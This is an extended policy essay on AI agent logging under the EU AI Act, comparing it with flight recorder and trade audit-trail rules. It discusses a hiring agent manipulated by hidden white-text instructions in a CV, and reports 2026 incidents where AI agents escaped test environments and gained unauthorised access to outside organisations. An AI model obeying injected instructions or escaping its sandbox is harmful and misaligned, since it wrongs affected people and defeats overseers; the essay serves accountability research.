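There is a good argument that the CV text belongs in the log. A system that obeys instructions hidden in a CV may treat the other applicants unfairly, so receiving such a CV is a situation that may put fundamental rights at risk. A provider cannot identify that situation from a list of scores. Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to resist manipulation by outsiders, with measures to detect such attacks where appropriate. A provider that installed a detector but did not record its results would struggle to prove that the detector worked.

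A company could reply that Article 12 requires the recording of "events", and that the event is the arrival of a CV, which the file number records. The biometric list supports this reply because it shows that lawmakers expressly required input data for one category of system. The list is expressly a minimum for that category, so the general duty could still require input data elsewhere, but a cautious authority might hesitate to fine a company on that basis.

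From the minimal log, an investigator would learn that one application scored 97 and that a recruiter approved it at 10:40. A hidden instruction, a fault in text extraction, or an excellent candidate could each explain that score. The best remaining evidence might be the CV, if the employer still has it. The investigator could copy its text into a plain document, find the line of white text, and rerun the ranking with and without it. A clear difference would be strong evidence that the line affected the score, provided the model company had not replaced the model in the meantime.

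Timing could defeat the inquiry altogether. If the employer discovered the line eight months later, both companies might already have deleted their logs lawfully.

The incident rules might not help either. Nobody has died and no infrastructure has failed, so the case would count as a serious incident only if the ranking breached a law that protects fundamental rights, such as a ban on discrimination. An applicant who cheats his way to the top wrongs the others, but it is far from obvious that this breaches such a law. If it does not, Article 73 would not oblige the provider to report the case, investigate it or warn anyone before altering the system.

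### The argument over open wording

Article 12 covers systems that have little in common. A credit-scoring model may take in forty numbers and return one, so a full record of each decision fits on one line. The hiring agent reads hundreds of documents and may call several tools for each. A single list of mandatory fields would either omit information the agent should record or require pointless entries for the scoring model. The list would also become outdated, since few people were thinking about logs of tool calls when the Commission proposed the Act in 2021. Standards bodies can revise a technical standard more easily than the EU can amend a law.

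Open wording can also require more than a list would. Companies tend to treat a list as their whole duty, whereas "appropriate to the intended purpose" gives an authority grounds to say that an agent that rejects job applicants needs a transcript. Open wording also leaves room to protect privacy. A rule that every high-risk system must store its complete inputs would create large new collections of CVs, medical details and bank records, many of which investigators would never open.

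The provider will initially decide what is appropriate, even though it pays for storage and may have to answer for what the log shows. An authority can disagree, but usually only after something has gone wrong. A fine may then improve later logs, but it can't recover text that the provider never saved. Inconsistent logs also make research across cases harder. If one provider keeps whole CVs, another keeps summaries and a third keeps file numbers, researchers can't compare how often the providers' agents obey hidden instructions.

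The case for open wording assumed that the standards would be ready in time. The generality of Article 12 will have done little damage if they specify what systems that read free text and call tools must log, but the problem in the hiring example will remain if they cover only how to format and protect whatever a company chooses to log. As a compromise, lawmakers could keep the general test but add a short minimum for agents, like the biometric list: the inputs the model received, the tool calls and their results, and the model version. Those items apply to a hiring agent as readily as to one that pays invoices. Lawmakers would still need to answer the privacy objection, probably through the limits on access that Chan and colleagues propose.

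### Agents outside the high-risk list

Most of the agents in the news would not fall under Article 12, because the uses listed in Annex III do not include writing code, answering email or paying invoices. An agent that deletes a company's database may do far more damage than one that misranks a job applicant, but the Act does not require an automatic log of what the first agent did unless the system also serves a listed use.

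Whether a system counts as high-risk can depend on how the customer uses it. Under Article 25, a company that changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. An office manager who tells a general assistant to sort a folder of CVs could therefore make the employer responsible for logging capabilities that it cannot build. It is unclear how often this will happen or whether authorities will pursue it.

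The companies that make the underlying models have separate duties. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms that the rules for general-purpose models cover models used in AI agents. Under Article 55, providers of the most advanced models, which may pose "systemic risks" such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control, must also assess and reduce those risks. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the further requirement that these providers "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents without undue delay. The Commission has published a template for these reports and said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

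The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from 2025, adds detail. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. Signatories commit to making a first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. Their reports should cover the chain of events and the root cause, including the model outputs that led to the harm and the inputs and failed safeguards that contributed to those outputs. This is much closer to what Ezell and colleagues ask for than anything in Article 12. But the reporting commitment applies after an incident, and the Code does not require companies to routinely log every agent run, which would give them the records to write such a report.

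The AI Office has strong powers to obtain existing records. It can demand documents and information from model providers and can evaluate a model itself. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer quoted by The Next Web, points out that refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own". The Act requires logs to be kept for high-risk systems but says little about what they must contain. It has no equivalent rule for advanced models, so transcripts may no longer exist when the AI Office requests them.

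### Whether the summer 2026 incidents were reportable

OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test environment hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to such events.

Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the OpenAI incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI did inform the AI Office, but that doesn't settle whether the law required it to.

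The opposing argument relies on Article 2(8), which excludes "research, testing or development activity" on systems and models before they reach the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers read this as excluding testing from the Act. On that view, an internal cybersecurity evaluation is clearly testing, whatever the model did during it.

The exclusion may not apply, for two reasons. First, it covers only activity before release, so it offers no obvious protection if the tested model was already on sale. If a company tested a released model alongside an unreleased one, the exclusion could cover only the unreleased one, even within a single incident. Second, the exclusion does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", and an agent that attacks a live company is acting in the real world. This second argument looks weaker, because the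 Act defines such testing as the temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, in order to gather reliable data, and OpenAI did not set out to run its trial on Hugging Face.

A break-in at a software platform does not clearly fall under any of the four harms in the definition of a serious incident, unless the stolen data or damaged systems amount to serious harm to property or the breach violates people's fundamental rights. The Code of Practice addresses this by naming cybersecurity breaches, but it binds only its signatories.

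The Commission may not need to establish that the companies had to report the incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to Bloomberg, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The case would then depend more on whether the companies had adequately assessed and reduced their models' risks than on the exact legal status of the break-ins. The companies could still invoke the research exclusion, so this approach is also untested.

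### The AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The incidents happened before 2 August 2026, and until that date the regulator could engage with model providers only informally. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Reuters) reports that Commission officials said on 31 July that they were in talks with both companies.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers whose models pose systemic risks received extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, later said the questions covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models can't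 escape.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was looking into the two companies over the hacks. Constantin's account adds that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent requests. So even with cooperative companies and new powers, the regulator did not get the information it needed from the first set of documents.

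In November, the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. A company could answer most of these questions in prose, without producing the transcript of any run.

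That leaves the regulator dependent on the companies' own accounts. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society and other groups make a similar complaint about the rules for advanced models in general. They argue that the most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

By 6 December 2026 the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Stanciuc reports that it may do so in December or January, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was still assessing the replies.

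### State laws in America

In July 2025 China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Since then California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models. All three laws focus on published safety frameworks and incident reports rather than automatic records of what a model does in use.

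California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". The report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description of it, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Unlike the EU's definition, the law can cover a model that deceives its own developer to evade controls even if nobody is harmed, provided that this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But it counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, which is narrower than the EU's definition, so an agent that escaped and hacked another company might not qualify.

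New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. This improves the chance that transcripts still exist when the state learns of an incident, but gives the company less time to find the cause before it reports. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large developers, the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors who want to check a company's incident reports will need records to check them against, so the audits may put more pressure on companies to keep good records than the reporting deadlines do.

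## How flight recorder and trade reporting rules compare with the Act

Article 12 of the AI Act sets the purposes a log must serve and leaves most of its contents to the provider. The US rule on flight data recorders, *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes* (eCFR), gives airlines far less choice. It lists 91 parameters by name. With a few exceptions for old models, an airline may not fly a large turbine-powered aircraft unless its recorder stores the parameters required for the aircraft's age.

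### What a flight data recorder stores

The list includes time, altitude, airspeed, heading, engine power, autopilot modes and cockpit warnings. Some entries are most useful in pairs. For example, the recorder stores both how far the pilot pressed the rudder pedals and the rudder's position, so an investigator can compare the command with the response.

The number of parameters an aircraft must record depends on when it was built. It is 18 or 22 for most aircraft made up to October 1991, 34 for those made after that, 57 for those made after August 2000 and 88 for those made after August 2002. Recent Boeing 737s must record three more, which regulators added after accidents involving that model's rudder.

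About a third of the entries apply only "when an information source is installed". If an aircraft already measures wind speed, for example, the recorder must store it, but the owner doesn't have to fit a new sensor. A similar condition could work for agents. A company would have to save the reasoning trace if its model produces one, but would not have to choose a model that does.

The recorder must run from the start of the take-off roll to the end of the landing roll, and the airline must keep the data from the most recent 25 hours of operation. After an accident that ends the flight and requires immediate notice to the US accident board, the airline must remove the recorder and keep its data for at least 60 days, or longer if the authorities ask. The AI Act does not explicitly require the log to be saved after an incident.

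### How the rules specify a parameter

Naming a parameter would achieve little if an airline could record it once a minute with a poor sensor. The regulations therefore include tables that set a standard for each one. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix B to Part 121*, which applies to some older aircraft, has this entry for vertical acceleration, measured in multiples of normal gravity (g):

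| Column | Entry | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Range | −3 g to +6 g | The lowest and highest values the system must be able to record |
| Accuracy | ±1% of maximum range, apart from a datum error of ±5% | How far a reading may be from the true value; a datum error is a constant offset |
| Sampling | 8 times a second | How often the system takes a reading |
| Resolution | 0.01 g | The smallest change that shows up in the data |

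The sampling rate depends on how quickly a quantity can change. Heading needs only one reading a second, but vertical acceleration needs more because a hard landing is over in a moment. An aircraft touching down at 70 metres per second travels about nine metres between readings of vertical acceleration.

The tables in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix M to Part 121* (2012) also require recorded values to meet the accuracy standard even while a parameter is changing, or reversing, as fast as it can. Otherwise, a system could be accurate in steady flight but lag behind a sudden movement, when an investigator most needs accurate readings.

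Appendix M requires all recorded data to be correlated in time to within one second. The clock can be a simple counter that advances every four seconds from 0 to 4095 and restarts after about four and a half hours. That is usually enough for one aircraft, where a single system records everything, but it would not work for comparing records from two trading firms.

The flight recorder rules also cover readability. A recorder stores numbers that must be converted into feet, degrees or switch positions, and federal regulations (eCFR) require the airline to keep the documents needed for the conversion. Article 12 does not expressly require an AI company to keep a similar key, so it could keep an intact log whose field names only a former employee understands.

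Current standards require a flight recorder's memory unit to survive an impact of 3,400 g and an hour in a fire at 1,100 °C. The recorder must also carry a device that helps searchers find it under water. American design rules require a way to check before a flight that the recorder is storing data. An airline may erase only the oldest hour of data to test the system.

### Voice recording and the move to 25 hours

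A list of parameters cannot capture what the pilots said to each other, so aviation law requires a second device, the cockpit voice recorder. It records speech, radio calls and every other sound in the cockpit, so nobody has to decide in advance which sentences will matter. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's rule *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), investigators can use engine noise, alarms and clicks to work out engine speed or the time of an event. They can also judge from the conversation how well the crew understood the situation.

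The first cockpit voice recorders, in 1966, held 30 minutes of sound. American rules later required two hours, after which the device records over the oldest sound. A crash that cuts the power stops the overwriting, but after a near miss the aircraft may make several more flights before anyone reports the problem. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) listed 14 events between 2003 and 2018 in which the recording had been overwritten. By January 2024 it had counted at least 14 more.

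The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, and the EU had already set a 25-hour standard for cockpit voice recorders on heavy aircraft made from 2021. Congress required the same duration in 2024, and the FAA's rule of 2 February 2026 extended it to further types of new aircraft. According to the FAA's August 2026 notice, *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, airliners built since 16 May 2025 must already comply, and existing airliners have until 16 May 2030. Most other aircraft must comply only if built from February 2027 or February 2029, depending on their weight.

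Neither technology nor the price of new equipment seems to explain the delay. The FAA found that a 25-hour recorder costs at most about $5,209 more than a two-hour one. Refitting older aircraft costs more, at roughly $25,000 each for the recorder alone, or $582 million for the whole existing fleet.

Pilots objected mainly because of privacy. Some feared that employers would misread private conversations and that crews would start to censor themselves, which could be dangerous. The FAA replied that it is not allowed to use the recordings to fine pilots or act against their licences, and that the benefit to investigators outweighed the privacy risk. But it also said that it has no control over what an airline does with a recording after getting it back, so the pilots' concern was reasonable and the FAA's answer covered only part of it.

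### The Consolidated Audit Trail

Market regulators have a different problem, because the events they investigate are spread across many firms. An investor's order may go to one broker, pass to a second and reach an exchange, where the investor cancels it a moment later. The older American system for requesting records, known as "electronic blue sheets", covers only completed trades, so regulators can't use it to detect spoofing, in which a trader misleads others about demand by placing orders they intend to cancel.

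The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 613 in 2012 to close that gap. The rule, summarised in the SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), covers orders for listed shares and options across all markets. It applies from when an order begins through any routing, change, cancellation or execution. The Consolidated Audit Trail is built from order records, whereas blue sheets are essentially transaction reports.

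The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes how the system links different firms' records of an order. Each firm gives the order its own identifier and reports how it handled the order. A central database then matches the identifiers wherever one firm passes the order to another, in what the plan calls a "daisy chain", and gives the linked sequence one number. In the example above, a regulator could look up that number and see the first broker, the second broker, the exchange and the cancellation together.

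Janssen found this kind of link missing from the deal-room log, though this one shows only that one order led to another, not why the investor placed the order.

The links take time to build. Firms must report by 8 a.m. on the day after a trade and have until the third day to correct errors. Regulators receive raw data on the second day and the corrected, linked version on the sixth. This schedule suits investigations that last months, but it would be slow for anyone trying to stop an attack in progress.

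Linking records also makes precise clocks less necessary. Exchanges must keep their clocks within 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) of official time, according to WatersTechnology's *Clock Synchronization for CAT Plan Still Lacking, Sources Say*. The usual tolerance for brokers is 50 milliseconds, so two brokers' clocks could differ by up to 100 milliseconds even if both complied. Without linked records, nobody could tell which of two events less than 100 milliseconds apart came first. When an identifier shows that one firm passed an order to the other, the sequence is clear regardless of the clocks. Companies whose agents delegate work to one another could use the same method.

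### Customer identifiers and the cost of the trail

The Consolidated Audit Trail was originally meant to hold customers' names, addresses and social security numbers. One critic, the head of an industry group, called it "a honeypot of sensitive investor information", as quoted in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026). The SEC gradually granted exemptions, and in January 2026 it approved a permanent change that removed customers' personal details.

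The trail now identifies customers by a coded number. A broker converts the customer's social security or tax number into an interim code, and a separate secure system converts that code into the final number. A regulator can then follow one customer across several brokers without learning the customer's identity, and asks the brokers for the name only if the investigation needs it. The SEC acknowledges that the method is weaker for foreign customers, who may give different identity documents to different brokers and so receive more than one number.

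The system has cost far more than planned. In 2016 the SEC estimated running costs of about $56 million a year, but the exchanges' first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. One reason was that the trail took in 154 trillion events in 2024, compared with the roughly 14.6 trillion records a year expected in the plan. The 2026 budget is down to about $156 million, partly because the operators may now delete data after three years.

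The consolidated audit trail was also slow to arrive. The SEC approved the exchanges' detailed plan in 2016, and the exchanges declared the system complete only in July 2024, 12 years after Rule 613. Like the AI Act, the rule left much of the detail to others. The exchanges decide how firms report, according to the SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)*. But the rule itself specified which events to record, and the SEC had to approve the plan. For most high-risk systems, Article 12 of the Act neither specifies the events nor requires a regulator to approve the details.

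On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 613, run the audit trail itself with money from Congress, and have exchanges and brokers report largely the same data directly to it under a new Rule 17a-26. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), most clocks would have to be accurate to within 50 milliseconds, and those used only for manual orders and allocation reports to within one second. Firms would have to check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day. They would keep the results for three years, so an investigator could find out whether a timestamp was reliable. The public can comment until 25 January 2027.

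### Naming the algorithm under MiFID II

Since 2018, the EU's second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II) and its companion regulation have required firms to fill in a field identifying the algorithm behind a trade. This field matters a good deal for AI, though Rule 613's critics and supporters rarely discuss it.

Delegated Regulation 2017/590, the technical standard on transaction reports, lists 65 fields. Firms send each report to a national regulator by the end of the next working day. Field 57 identifies the person or algorithm within the firm that decided to buy or sell, and field 59 identifies the one responsible for carrying out that decision, for instance by choosing the exchange.

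Suppose a fund manager's program decides to sell 100,000 shares, and a second program splits the sale into small orders over an afternoon. If the price collapses, the regulator can use the identifiers in the trade reports to find which two programs to examine. The firm creates the identifiers, but each must belong to one set of code or one trading strategy, and the firm must use it consistently and never reassign it.

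The fields don't explain the decision, but they are useful because investigators can link them to other records. Under Delegated Regulation 2017/589, a firm must record each material change to its trading software, including when it was made, who made it and who approved it. MiFID II also lets a regulator demand a description of the firm's strategies, limits and controls. A comparable rule for AI would put a model version and a scaffold version in every record and require a history of changes to both, much like the version attestation that Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose.

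When several people or algorithms contribute to executing a trade, the firm has to name the one with primary responsibility in the trade reporting fields, using criteria it sets in advance. This weakness would be greater with AI agents. If three agents negotiate a purchase, the record could leave out the one that made the mistake.

Trading venues must also keep order records, including changes and cancellations, for at least five years. Under the EU's original standard, clocks must be accurate to within 100 microseconds for high-frequency firms, one millisecond for most other electronic trading and one second for deals negotiated by voice. A 2024 amendment extended the duty to synchronise clocks to more types of firm. In 2025, the EU's markets authority opened a review aimed at simplifying overlapping reports.

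MiFID II also requires firms to record telephone calls and electronic messages about many kinds of order. Like the flight recorder rules, it combines a list of fields with a raw recording of what people said.

### Who investigates, and for what purpose

Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind ICAO's standards, the sole objective of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The country where an accident happens normally leads the inquiry, and the countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built may send representatives. Annex 13 also restricts the use of cockpit recordings for other purposes, unless a competent authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the harm it may do to future investigations.

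American law follows the same approach. The NTSB has no power to fine anyone, and people who sue for damages may not use its reports as evidence. The agency may publish relevant parts of a voice recording's transcript but not the audio. These limits encourage pilots and manufacturers to cooperate, but they don't prevent a criminal case. One pilots' union told the FAA that some countries use voice recordings in prosecutions.

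Market regulators use their records partly to punish misconduct. The SEC uses audit trails to watch for abuse, reconstruct market events and bring enforcement cases. A trader who runs a spoofing scheme has a reason to hide it, but the exchange and the other brokers have reported the same orders, so hiding it would require false records at several firms.

The AI Act also allows fines, but companies keep their own logs. The Act lacks the protection that encourages candour after an air accident, and it doesn't provide for the outside copies that make market investigators less dependent on firms' candour. Companies would have less reason to keep minimal records if investigators could use certain records only to find causes, or if someone else held a copy of the logs.

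### The three regimes compared

| | Flight recorders (US) | Trade and order records (US and EU) | AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a record | Take-off to landing for data; power on for voice | Each order event in the US trail; each completed trade for an EU transaction report | "Events" relevant to risk and monitoring |
| How exactly the law specifies content | Up to 91 named parameters, each with a technical standard, plus all cockpit sound | Named events and fields; 65 fields in an EU transaction report | By purpose only, except for a short list for remote biometric identification |
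| Clock precision | Data correlated to within one second | From 100 microseconds to one second, depending on the firm and activity | None specified |
| Retention | 25 hours of data; voice moving from 2 to 25 hours; longer after an accident | Three years in the US trail; five years for EU order records | At least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
| Who holds the records | The airline, until investigators take the recorder | A central US database; EU firms, venues and regulators | The provider or deployer that controls the log |
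| Who can read them | Accident investigators and the airline, with limits on disclosure | Market regulators; US exchanges in their regulatory role | The company; authorities that make a reasoned request to a provider |
| Protection against alteration | Armoured memory; narrow limits on erasure | Reports leave the firm; several firms report linked events | A general duty to resist outside attacks; no specific rule for logs |

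### How far a rule for agents could name its fields

Lawmakers could specify which data to record for aircraft and trades partly because most of it already existed in cockpit instruments and order messages. They also did not have to foresee everything at the start, because the aviation list grew over decades, from 18 parameters on some older aircraft to 91.

Some agent data is just as regular. When a model calls a tool, the scaffold usually receives the tool's name and a set of arguments in a fixed format. A law could require these fields, along with others such as the model version and the number of the run that started the current one. For an agent that pays invoices, the arguments might include the payee and the amount, which are as easy to list as the price and quantity of a trade. The run numbers would connect a payment agent to the scheduling agent that started it, as the daisy chain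 connects brokers.

The fields become less useful as the tools become more general. An agent that works through a shell might produce 500 entries that all name the same tool, while the arguments range from a one-word command to a long program. An investigator would have to read the text of the arguments, because there is no standard code for what a program does as there is for each listed share.

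The cockpit voice recorder is the better precedent for text. A law can require a full recording without predicting which words will matter, and still set exact standards for its quality. The aviation tables have columns for range, accuracy, sampling and resolution, and each has a rough equivalent for text. A rule could set the length of text that a system must store before cutting it off (range) and require the exact input the model received instead of a later reconstruction (accuracy). It could also specify whether companies must record every run or only a fraction (sampling) and whether a summary is enough (resolution). A regulator could test all four by giving an agent a known document and checking what reached the log.

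The approach used for cockpit recordings would only partly work for AI agents, because their records would need to be kept longer and full text is harder to anonymize than a trade. The Consolidated Audit Trail can replace a customer's name with a code because the name has its own field, but in an agent's transcript the name may appear in the middle of an email. A rule that required full text would therefore have to rely more on limiting who may read it and for what purpose, as aviation law does for voice recordings.

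## What air accident investigations got from mandated recorders

Two Boeing 737 crashes in the 1990s strongly influenced the 91 parameters in the US flight recorder rule. Both aircraft carried a working recorder, but neither recorded the measurements investigators most needed. The NTSB took ten years to explain the first crash.

### United 585 and USAir 427

On 3 March 1991, United Airlines Flight 585 was approaching Colorado Springs when it rolled to the right, pitched nose down and hit a field. All 25 people aboard died. The flight data recorder stored five parameters: altitude, airspeed, heading, vertical acceleration and when the crew used the radio. These were enough to trace the fall. The Flight Safety Foundation described a rapid loss of height, airspeed above 200 knots and acceleration above 4 g. But the recorder held no data on the rudder, the pilots' controls or the angle of roll.

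The voice recording contained little to explain the crash, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fatal Flight Record*. The aircraft's history suggested a control fault, because crews had twice reported "abrupt, uncommanded rudder movement" in the week before, and United had made repairs each time. Wind was another possible cause, because wind blowing over the Rocky Mountains can form rotors, rolling columns of air strong enough to upset an aircraft. After 21 months, the NTSB closed the case without naming a probable cause because it could not decide between a rotor and a control fault.

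On 8 September 1994 a second 737, USAir Flight 427, rolled left and dived into the ground near Pittsburgh, killing all 132 people aboard. The NTSB had an "extremely fragmented aircraft" and a recorder that captured only 11 parameters. This time the parameters included roll and pitch angles, but still not the position of the rudder or its pedals.

Investigators therefore had to infer what the rudder had done. In a kinematic study, engineers calculate the forces that must have produced an aircraft's recorded motion. They subtract the forces they can account for, and the remainder must come from the control surfaces or the surrounding air. Flight 427 had just crossed another airliner's turbulent wake, which seriously complicated the analysis, so the NTSB had test pilots fly a 737 through such wakes to measure the effect. The recorded motion fitted a rudder that had swung fully to the left, and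 US Airways wrote that all parties seemed to agree on this, according to AVweb's *USAir 427*.

They did not agree on why it had swung. A startled pilot might have pressed the left pedal and held it down, or the rudder might have moved against the pilot's command. Either would produce the same motion, and Boeing called the recorder data "inadequate to prove definitive events". Measurements of the force on each pedal would have helped, because a pilot fighting a faulty rudder presses the opposite pedal from one commanding the turn.

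Investigators had to fill the gap with other evidence. Specialists studied the first officer's breathing and grunts on the voice recording and judged that he was straining against something. Engineers also tested the unit that moves the rudder, in which a valve with two slides, one inside the other, directs hydraulic fluid. When they chilled the unit and pumped hot fluid into it, the outer slide jammed. Further work showed that the inner slide could then travel too far and send the fluid the wrong way, so the rudder would move left when the pilot pressed the right pedal.

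A third aircraft also helped investigators. In June 1996, the crew of Eastwind Airlines Flight 517 briefly lost control of a 737 near Richmond, Virginia, but landed it safely, so investigators could interview the pilots and examine the intact aircraft.

The NTSB adopted its final report, *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain, USAir Flight 427* (1999), four and a half years after the crash. The NTSB (1999) described the inquiry as the longest aviation investigation in its 32-year history. The report concluded that the rudder had "most likely" moved opposite to the pilots' command because of a jammed valve. This caution was justified because the valve bore no mark that proved a jam.

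The agency then returned to the Colorado crash and gave the same explanation in *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain, United Airlines Flight 585* (2001). Investigators could now compare the crash with two similar events, though nobody had found new data on the old recorder. This is an argument for keeping the records of unsolved cases.

### How the list of parameters grew

In February 1995, long before it knew the cause of the Pittsburgh crash, the NTSB asked the FAA to have every airline 737 record its control inputs and control surface positions by the end of that year. The FAA considered the deadline unworkable. *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Rules* (1996) proposed a broader change covering most airliners, which the FAA adopted in July 1997.

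The FAA's *Air carrier certification and operations* explains that under the 1997 rule, the number of parameters a flight recorder must capture depends on the aircraft's age. Even the shortest list includes the rudder and the pedals. Airlines had until August 2001 to refit older aircraft, so a 737 could legally fly with much the same gap in its recorded data for up to seven years after the Pittsburgh crash.

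The NTSB still wanted 737s to record additional parameters, and in recommendations that the FAA has published, it asked for them by July 2000. The FAA's final rule, *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Regulations for Boeing 737 Airplanes* (2008), came more than eight years after that date and covered only 737s built after August 2000. By then the FAA had ordered airlines to fit a redesigned rudder system, so the extra data came too late to inform the repair.

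Later investigations also exposed problems with data quality. Some aircraft smoothed the signals from their sensors before recording them, which could make a sudden movement look slower or smaller than it was. This hampered the inquiry into American Airlines Flight 587, which crashed in New York in 2001 after rapid rudder movements broke off its tail fin. The recorder had stored the required rudder data, but investigators could not rely on it as recorded. The FAA's *Filtered Flight Data* (2010) bans such smoothing for some signals unless the airline can show that the original data can be accurately reconstructed. An AI company that logs only a summary of each web page its agent reads would create the same problem, and the original text would be much harder to reconstruct.

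### Recordings lost to overwriting and power failure

On 5 January 2024, a panel filling an unused doorway blew out of Alaska Airlines Flight 1282, a Boeing 737 MAX 9, minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The crew landed safely and nobody died. The flight data recorder preserved the sudden drop in cabin pressure. The cockpit voice recorder also survived, but it recorded over the whole event because nobody cut its power in time. Investigators had to rely on interviews to learn how the pilots had communicated in the noise after the cockpit door burst open.

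No cockpit recording could have explained why the panel came off. The NTSB concluded from marks on the recovered panel that four bolts had been missing. A photograph from Boeing's factory showed the panel in place with bolts missing, after workers had opened it for rivet repairs. Boeing could find no record of who had opened it, and the factory's security footage had been overwritten.

In its final report of June 2025, the NTSB attributed the accident to Boeing's failure to train, guide and oversee its workers well enough for them to follow the process for removing parts. That process was partly meant to document such work. The missing record that investigators most needed was factory paperwork from months before the flight. The equivalent for an AI agent would be a change log showing who removed a filter from the scaffold.

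On 29 December 2024, Jeju Air Flight 2216, a Boeing 737-800, landed without its wheels down at Muan in South Korea, ran off the runway and hit a concrete-reinforced embankment, killing 179 of the 181 people on board. According to the investigators' preliminary report of January 2025, both recorders had stopped about four minutes before the impact, seconds before the crew declared an emergency over a bird strike. The crew made most of their decisions about the engines, the landing gear and the choice of runway during those unrecorded minutes.

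The investigators found bird feathers and blood in both engines. They also had radio recordings and airport video, which showed the aircraft's path but not what the pilots saw on their instruments or said to each other.

Regulators had known about this weakness for years. The FAA's *Revisions to Cockpit Voice Recorder and Digital Flight Data Recorder Regulations* (2008) required about ten minutes of backup power for the voice recorder on new aircraft from April 2010. The Jeju aircraft dated from 2009, so it would have been exempt even under the American rule.

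### The fuel switches on Air India 171

Investigators got much more from the recorders on Air India Flight 171, a Boeing 787 that crashed seconds after taking off from Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 260 people, some of them on the ground. The aircraft's two recorders each stored both flight data and cockpit sound. The one in the tail was too badly damaged to read by conventional means, but investigators recovered about 49 hours of flight data and two hours of sound from the one at the front, which had its own power supply.

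The *Preliminary Report* (2025) of India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) gives the main findings, and FinTech BizNews' *Fuel Supply To Engines Was Cut Off* (2025) reproduces much of it. About three seconds after lift-off, the switches that control fuel to the two engines went from "run" to "cutoff", one second apart, and both engines began to lose power. On the voice recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other replies that he did not. The first switch returned to "run" about ten seconds after the cutoff and the second about four seconds later. Both engines relit, but the aircraft was too low to recover. The recording ended 29 seconds after the switches first changed.

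The recorder also corrected a false impression from the wreckage. The thrust levers were found close to idle, but the data showed that they had stayed at take-off power until impact, so the crash or the fire must have moved them. Airport video confirmed that an emergency turbine, which provides power when the main systems fail, had dropped into the airstream.

Yet the record did not establish why the switches had changed. A pilot could have moved them deliberately or by mistake, or the switches or their wiring could have been faulty. The exchange between the pilots is evidence that at least one of them noticed the cutoff, but the preliminary report does not identify the speakers. The denial in that exchange also does not prove that nobody touched the switches.

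Investigators searched maintenance files for evidence of a fault. In 2018 the FAA had warned airlines that the locking feature on similar switches, which guards against accidental movement, had been disengaged on some 737s. The warning was advisory, and Air India had not done the suggested inspection. Mechanics had replaced the module containing the switches in 2019 and 2023 for reasons unrelated to the switches, and nobody had reported a defect in them since. The investigators also tested the fuel supply and studied post-mortem reports on the crew.

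In July 2026 the Indian government told parliament that an examination of a 787 fuel switch had found no abnormality. The switch came from a different Air India aircraft from the one used for Flight 171, and that aircraft's pilot had reported a defect in February, according to The New Indian Express' *Govt says Boeing found no fault in Dreamliner fuel switch* (2026). The finding is therefore at most weak evidence about the switches on Flight 171.

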